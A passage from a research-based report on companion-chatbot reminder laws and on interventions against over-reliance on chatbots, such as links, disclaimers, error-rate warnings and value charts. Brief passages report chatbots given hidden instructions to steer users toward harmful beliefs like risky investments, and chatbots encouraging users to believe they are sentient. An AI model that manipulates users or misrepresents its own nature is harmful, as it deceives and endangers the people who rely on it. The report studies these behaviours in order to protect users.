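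The premises are somewhat in tension. If reminders do nothing because people already know they are talking to a machine, it is hard to see how reminders could also make them confide more or feel sadder. Reminders could do so by making people think about that fact, but Bores expects them to work in the same way. Showing that users know they are talking to a machine therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about what people do when they have that fact in mind.

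### What attached users know

There is good evidence that awareness and attachment can coexist. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, Laestadius tells Kokal (2026) about Replika users who formed friendships and romances with the app while fully aware that it was an AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early users of the voice mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o told the model things like "This is our last day together". They were testing an AI product, so they knew what it was. Many users also know that attachment carries risks. In a survey of 827 users of companion chatbots, described in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, respondents widely acknowledged the risk of dependency.

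But Laestadius also tells Kokal that a person can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. People can also come to see more of a mind in AI as they use it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a friendlier model slightly strengthened people's belief that AI is conscious. New York's notice doesn't contradict this belief, because a user can agree that the companion isn't human and still be convinced that it misses them.

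Campos-Castillo tells Higley that New York's reminder must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted section contains no such statement. People who object to reminding users that chatbots have no feelings are therefore partly objecting to a notice that New York doesn't require. Such a notice would at least address something that some users believe, though it might also be more painful to read.

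### Do people confide more in a machine?

*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) supports the premise that some people confide in AI because it isn't human. It found that people who saw generative AI as non-human worried less about being judged, and that those who worried less tended to disclose more deeply. People who felt that the AI followed their way of thinking also tended to disclose more deeply. These are correlations, and the paper acknowledges that people inclined to confide may have rated the AI as more similar to themselves afterwards. A review, *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, similarly notes that humanlike traits in a counselling chatbot sometimes make people disclose less.

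An experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues suggests the opposite. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 22 adults each talked to two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting. They also rated Sam as more capable of acting and feeling.

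If calling a chatbot human makes people open up, reminding them that it is a machine might make them confide less. However, most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too, so the difference probably came more from the introduction and the name than from a firm belief that Sam was human. Each person used both versions, which makes a small study more precise but also makes its purpose easier to guess. Some may have written more to Sam because they thought the researchers expected it.

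The two findings may also concern different kinds of disclosure. The script covered work, health, social life and personal goals, and the researchers counted words. People have little reason to fear judgment when they describe their job, but much more when they describe an affair or a relapse, which makes a listener who can't gossip more attractive. The experiment weakly suggests this, since people wrote less to D12 but used more emotional language, both positive and negative.

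Neither study compared a chatbot that reminds users it isn't human with one that doesn't. Everyone who opens a companion app has, in effect, already seen the machine label, and a reminder repeats it. The effect of that repetition, in either direction, could be much smaller than the difference between "Sam" and "D12".

### From confiding to attachment

Confiding in a chatbot seems to strengthen attachment to it, judging by the emotional conversations in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's relationships with AI companions, participants expressed dependence after they had shared their problems and received support. This order suggests that the chatbot's response matters as well as the confiding, and that a person who gets a useless answer may not come back.

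The trial also allows a rough estimate of how much reminders could backfire in this way. Emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points out of 100 compared with politics. If reminders shifted one conversation in ten from an impersonal subject to an emotional one, and the effect were proportional, reliance would rise by about 0.9 points, so the risk looks small for an average user. It could be larger for someone who already confides in the chatbot every night, though a reminder can't make that person confide much more.

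Reminders could also work in the opposite direction, by weakening users' attachment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a study by Hu and colleagues in which people who saw a companion AI as more humanlike were more attached to it. If that perception causes some of the attachment, a reminder that makes the chatbot seem less human should reduce it. But the study measured an association, and attachment may instead lead users to see their companion as more human.

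### Does less comfort mean less dependence?

Research on empathy seems to offer some support for reminders. Yin and colleagues (2024) and Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people value an empathetic message less when it carries an AI label. People who find a chatbot's sympathy less comforting may have less reason to return for it.

This doesn't necessarily follow, because the label in such studies changes what people think about the source, while a companion user already knows the source is a chatbot and has presumably discounted its sympathy. Comfort and dependence can also change separately, as enjoyment and sadness at parting did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A reminder could reduce enjoyment without reducing the longing, and someone with nobody else to talk to might spend more time with the chatbot to get the same relief.

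To give lawmakers the information they want, a trial of reminders would therefore have to measure how people cope without the chatbot and whether they spend more time with others, not just how warm or supportive the chatbot seems.

### Could a reminder hurt?

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people draw comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else. This person didn't need a reminder that the companion was an AI, so the quotation shows that the thought can hurt, but not how often a notice would prompt it in someone who wasn't already thinking it.

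Users react more strongly when a companion changes or disappears. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* reviews such cases, including a Norwegian interview study of 25 Replika users in which updates and glitches led to grief over a lost bond. Laestadius tells Kokal that some Replika users described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved in ways that broke the illusion. These people lost the personality they knew, at least for a while. A line of text above the chat doesn't change that personality, so these cases are a better argument against making the character itself say it isn't real than against a written notice. New York's rule doesn't require the character to say this, because a written notice is enough.

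The two researchers worry most that a vulnerable person who is told the companion doesn't exist in this reality may want to leave reality to join it. One young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message. This is a reason to take great care with isolated users, but a single case can't show that a reminder would cause or strengthen the wish.

### Wording and timing

The risk of distress probably depends on the conversation. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect a reminder to do less harm in a light exchange than when someone has turned to the chatbot out of loneliness, and they want research on when operators should pause reminders. A reminder on a three-hour timer appears whatever the conversation is about. New York's law requires operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, so they could use the same detection to delay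 a badly timed reminder. But the law's section on reminders makes no exception for such cases, and an operator who delayed one past the three hours would seem to break the law.

Users also don't learn from these reminders how accurate the chatbot is, who gave it instructions, or who profits when they keep using it. Warnings about a chatbot's goals have reduced political persuasion, while AI labels on political messages generally have not. A notice about a companion app's commercial interests would give users information that the label "AI" doesn't, but whether it would reduce their attachment is an open question.

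Even the best-worded reminders may not overcome the habit of seeing a mind in anything that talks. A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute questions whether disclaimers are enough and suggests that designers may need other ways to counter this habit.

A reminder to take a break can end a session without changing what the user believes. California's current notice for minors combines this reminder with the statement that the chatbot is not human. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, Oregon's law does the same, while Washington requires more frequent notices for minors but no suggestion of a break. If young users in California spent less time with companion chatbots after the rule began, the break reminder alone could explain the drop.

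### Children and people losing touch with reality

The claim that users already know that a chatbot is not human is best supported for adults who chose an app advertised as an AI. A child may not know this, or may know it only in the way they know a cartoon character is a drawing. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* describes a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot and who may have believed it was real. The notice gives new information to users who are mistaken about this. Kokal says in the interview that an expert panel of the American Psychological Association encourages developers to include such notices. Laestadius objects to repeated reminders, but she says a chatbot should never lie to a user about what it is.

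A person in a delusional spiral may also need a reminder that the chatbot is not human, but the usual notice might not address the delusion. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient, which is compatible with knowing that it is an AI. Someone who believes they have discovered a conscious mind inside a machine will readily agree that it isn't human. The chatbots in those logs also encouraged the belief that they were sentient, and what a chatbot writes between notices could outweigh one short reminder every three hours.

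Lawmakers have begun to restrict those claims directly, at least for minors. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) will prohibit companions from suggesting to a minor that they are human, alive or able to feel human emotions. It will also prohibit flattery and keep the existing reminders. Adam's Law will require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes a policy analyst who sees states going beyond disclosure to regulate how chatbots are designed, but warns that some of New York's categories are vague.

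These rules could protect children even if they never read a notice, but they don't cover the adults in the chat logs. Most states offer those adults either the reminder alone or no protection.

### How to test reminders

Campos-Castillo said in February 2026 that there was no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment. The evidence that they do harm is just as indirect. A useful trial would give people the same companion chatbot for several weeks and randomly assign them to one of four conditions: no notice, a notice that it isn't human, a notice that it has no feelings, or a suggestion to take a break. The break condition would show how much of any benefit comes from the interruption alone. Researchers would need to record how much people confide in the chatbot, how distressed they are after each notice, how long they keep using it, and how they feel when access ends.

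Laestadius points out to Kokal that the people of most concern are in emotional crisis, which researchers can't easily reproduce in a laboratory and an ethics board would hesitate to let them try. She would like the companies to open their data to researchers and commit to publishing whatever they find. That is probably the only way to learn about rare, severe reactions. But ordinary attachment is easier to study, since Kirk and colleagues measured it within a month.

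A company could also use the new laws to study reminders, because Washington requires periodic reminders for adults and Oregon doesn't. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The company could compare how its adult users in the two states change, much as the study of Reddit posts compared companion users with similar people.

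If daily use fell by 6 minutes in Washington and by 4 in Oregon, the estimate would be a reduction of 2 minutes. This assumes that, apart from the reminders, use was changing in the same way in both states. Other differences between the laws could also affect the estimate. For instance, Washington also requires operators to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age. The comparison would not work if companies showed everyone the same reminders for simplicity.

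## Warnings, sources and prompts shown at the moment of use

A link, a highlighted phrase or a warning beside an answer can help users judge that particular answer, which timed reminders don't do. Users don't have to remember a lesson and work out when it applies, so these measures might protect people whose mental model of the chatbot is still wrong.

### Explanations and links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers, half of which were wrong, from Theta, the fictional chatbot that Chen and colleagues later used to test their videos. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable links, both or neither. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average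 rates of agreement.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination (d') | Acceptance threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answer usually looked more plausible.

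Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. Links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Participants got 53% of the questions right when they saw links but no explanation, compared with 45% when they saw only Theta's answer.

Comparing two experiments is risky, but the links seem to have had a larger effect than Chen and colleagues' video about next-word prediction, which did not significantly change overall agreement with Theta.

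Much depends on the quality of the links, though. These came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Ding and colleagues found that even irrelevant citations raise trust, and someone trying to mislead users could link to pages that repeat the false claim. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 29 people wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking links, but this would not protect them from false answers that have links.

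Participants opened a page in only 26% of the cases where they could, and most of them (189 of 308) never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants ended up right 24% of the time if they didn't open a page and still only 37% if they did. People chose whether to open a page, so some of this gap may reflect how careful they were.

Users need a reason to click a link, and a lesson about chatbots might give them one. Researchers could test this by giving a quarter of participants only the lesson, a quarter only links, a quarter both, and a quarter neither.

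### Why an explanation can sell a false answer

An explanation of an answer gives reasons to believe it, but those reasons may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer. Explaining how the model works describes where the text comes from, including the text of those reasons.

Kim and colleagues got their explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, and it produced a justification each time. Participants rated how well the replies justified their answers at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. The explanations also made people more confident, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65% to 28%.

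Among people, being able to give reasons is some evidence of knowledge, because a person who is guessing soon runs out of them. By Bayes' rule, hearing an explanation should multiply the odds that an answer is right by

P(explanation | right) / P(explanation | wrong).

Suppose this ratio is 3 for guests at a dinner party. Someone who starts at even odds would be 75% sure of a claim after hearing a guest explain it. For a chatbot that explains everything it writes, the ratio is 1, so the presence of an explanation should not change the user's confidence. A user who applies the dinner-party ratio to the chatbot makes an error that an explanation of how the chatbot works could in principle correct.

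The content of an explanation can still help someone who reads it closely. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. One of Theta's explanations had more than two thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with self-contradictory wrong answers 70% of the time and with consistent wrong ones 83% of the time. The contradictions occurred naturally and only on some questions, so agreement may have been lower because those questions were easier.

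Software that points out contradictions would help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if contradictions are more common in wrong answers. That was true in this small set, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment, contradictions were just as common in right answers.

### Asking the chatbot to try again

Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. When ChatGPT's first reply was wrong, participants accepted its answer in 9 of 13 cases. The researchers then had them repeat the tasks with suggested prompts, such as requests for sources or for reasons the answer might be wrong.

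Participants gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 tasks. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8, so the extra conversation tended to reassure them. Over both rounds, they reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. These numbers are very small, and people may not like to change an answer they have just given, but suggested prompts seem to help most when they bring in information from outside the chat.

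### A disclaimer, highlighting and a withheld answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes to the advice itself. They recruited 400 Americans, who answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four versions:

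- ordinary advice
- the same advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify it, since the chatbot might not know their full context
- the same advice with the words the model was unsure of highlighted in red or pink
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

The table covers only cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it.

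| Version | LSAT: adopted right advice | LSAT: adopted wrong advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: followed unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, all three changes reduced over-reliance, by 12 to 19 percentage points. Withholding the answer and highlighting also appeared to increase under-reliance, by 8 and 14 points respectively, but neither increase was statistically significant. Only the disclaimer seemed to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. The d' calculated from these rates rose from about 0.3 with ordinary advice to 0.7 with the disclaimer, while c barely changed.

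Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the first column by the second, and only the disclaimer improved this ratio significantly (p = .04). But more suspicious users can score higher without being any better at telling right advice from wrong. Ana and Ben, the two imaginary users who were equally good at this, would score 1.7 and 3.1. The researchers also tested the ratio twelve times across both tasks, so one such result could easily be due to chance. On the jars, the disclaimer left d' at about 0.6 and only made people more cautious.

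A disclaimer attached to every answer is unlikely to tell people which ones to doubt. It might make them reread the question, which helps with a logic puzzle but hardly at all with estimating the number of chickpeas in a jar. Participants couldn't have followed the disclaimer's advice to verify answers, because they had instructions not to consult outside sources.

Interpreting the highlighting correctly depended on the user's mental model. It marked words to which the language model had given a low probability, but a language model can split probability between two phrasings of a correct fact, or give a high probability to a common misconception. The researchers told participants that red meant uncertain but not how they had measured uncertainty. A reader who doesn't know that an improbable word can be accurate may doubt a correct sentence instead of a false one.

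Each measure had a drawback. Withholding the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice about the jars, relative to the time they had spent on their own estimate. Highlighting also slowed people down and made the advice seem less accurate and less helpful. The disclaimer took almost no extra time. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence generally rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one, most clearly with highlighting. With the disclaimer, following wrong advice raised confidence less than following right advice did.

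### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

A warning can also state how often an AI fails. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings with an imaginary diagnostic system rather than a chatbot. Participants played doctors who had to decide whether tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells. The AI suggested a diagnosis for each of the first 60 samples and was wrong about all ten samples of one borderline kind. Participants then judged 25 samples without the AI.

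| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors on that kind of sample, with the AI | Errors on that kind of sample afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
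| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | The same warning, but they never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

The last column shows that people kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers switched the AI off. They had learned its bias, and checking each answer as it arrives would not undo that.

Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the risk of error works better than stating accuracy. People who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those who read nothing, at least in the second half of the assisted task, while people who read "80% correct" did not. But the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the advantage of the "20% wrong" wording is only a trend. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which the paper cites, found that both wordings lowered trust to a similar degree.

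The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment but not significantly in the third, where warned people using the AI made almost as many errors as unwarned people. The warning may have helped afterwards, when people worked alone, but that difference was not significant either.

Where the warnings worked, people became more selective. In the first experiment, participants who read "20% wrong" misjudged 7% of the equally difficult samples that the AI had right, compared with 5% for those who read no warning, so the warning had not made them reject good advice. This is probably because the task was easy. People who never used the AI got nearly everything right, so participants who doubted a label could check it by looking at the cells. Puppart and Aru's students had no such way to resolve their doubts.

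### What a number adds

A general caution is true of a system that fails once in a thousand answers and of one that fails every other time. A number lets people compare the AI with themselves. Suppose a question has two options, the person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree,

odds that the AI is right = q(1 − p) / [p(1 − q)].

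If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who is right 95% of the time should expect it to be right in only 17% of their disagreements, so they should keep their own answer. Someone who is right 60% of the time should expect the AI to be right in 73% of disagreements, so they should switch to its answer. Both should expect about 12 AI errors in 60 samples, and anyone who has found none by the end has probably missed some.

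This can't be the full explanation, because "80% correct" gives the same information as a 20% error rate. Vicente and Matute suggest that people regard 80% as good enough to rely on, while a stated error rate makes them watch for errors. They did not compare a number with a general caution in the same experiment, so the idea that being specific helps is still a guess.

Knowing the AI's error rate may not be enough to protect people, either. At the end of the first experiment, people who had read nothing about accuracy estimated the rate at 22% on average. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true figure of 17%, but they had made the most errors. They may have formed this belief too late to use it.

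A chatbot that answers questions on every subject has no single error rate. An error rate for one kind of task would be more useful, but it would need updating with each new model. Vicente and Matute note that people told that a model may be biased can trust it less even when it is fair, so an outdated warning could do harm.

### Flags on manipulative replies

Telling users a chatbot's error rate does little to protect them from one that selects true facts for a hidden purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that labels manipulation. 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with hidden instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and users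 could click it to see the phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve.

People with the interface moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people without it. Those with the interface also rated the chatbot's intentions lower (3.5 out of 7, against 5.0). The interface therefore seems to work partly by changing the user's mental model, specifically their belief about whose interests the chatbot serves, but it does so during the conversation and with examples.

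The 78% reduction is larger than what either Orchinik and Rand or Rauchfleisch and Jungherr achieved by warning people in advance. But the experiments used different topics and chatbots. This one also tested the notice, tutorial, tags and summary only as a package, so the opening notice alone might have produced most of the effect.

People who saw the tags rarely challenged the chatbot's motives (4.6% of their messages) and went along with it without any resistance in 40.5% of their messages. Their intention to act on its advice fell less than their opinion of its ethics. People who went along more often tended to move further towards the harmful belief (r = 0.28), but this may be because those who were harder to persuade argued more. The researchers analysed only the messages of people who had the interface, so it is unclear whether it made them argue more.

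The experiment also cannot show whether users became better at telling manipulation from honest advice. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so rejecting all of its advice would have looked like success. A fair test would also need an honest chatbot and some mistaken tags.

Mistaken tags would be common in practice. In the experiment, the chatbot planned which tactic to use before writing each reply, and the tags came from that plan. A real manipulator would not share its plan. When the researchers tried using a language model to identify the tactics from the text, its labels barely agreed with those of two human readers (κ between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two readers agreed only moderately with each other.

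Even a much better detector could produce mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. If 20 in every 1,000 replies were manipulative, a detector that caught 80% of these and wrongly tagged 10% of the others would tag 16 manipulative replies and 98 honest ones, so 86% of its tags would be wrong. Users would learn either to ignore the tags or to distrust honest replies.

### Describing an AI's values to writers

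In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler method that needs no detector. They had 149 people in India and the United States write two short texts, such as one about a favourite food, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue. Before writing, some saw bar charts of the AI's "values", which were its answers to 15 survey questions on topics such as the importance of family and religion.

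AI text made up 36% of the finished text among people who saw no charts and 24% among those who saw charts without first filling in the survey. Two other groups filled in the survey before seeing the charts, and one of these saw its answers next to the AI's. Neither group used significantly less AI text than people who saw no charts. The paper's headline figure of a 20% reduction averages all three groups that saw charts. The statistical test also seems to treat each person's two texts as independent, which makes the one significant result look more certain than it is.

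The researchers had expected the direct comparison to work best. They suggest it may have made the AI seem more like a person and so more trustworthy, but they didn't measure this.

Using less of the AI's text doesn't show that writers judged it better. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the charts, so writers who used less weren't picking out the slanted parts. They may have become generally warier, or taken the charts as a hint to write more themselves. Their texts also resembled one another less, which is a benefit if the worry is that everybody's writing will sound the same.

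The result is consistent with the failure of warnings about biased autocomplete, because those experiments measured people's attitudes, while Gao and colleagues measured how much of the AI's text writers kept. A writer could keep less of the text and still come to share the opinions in it.
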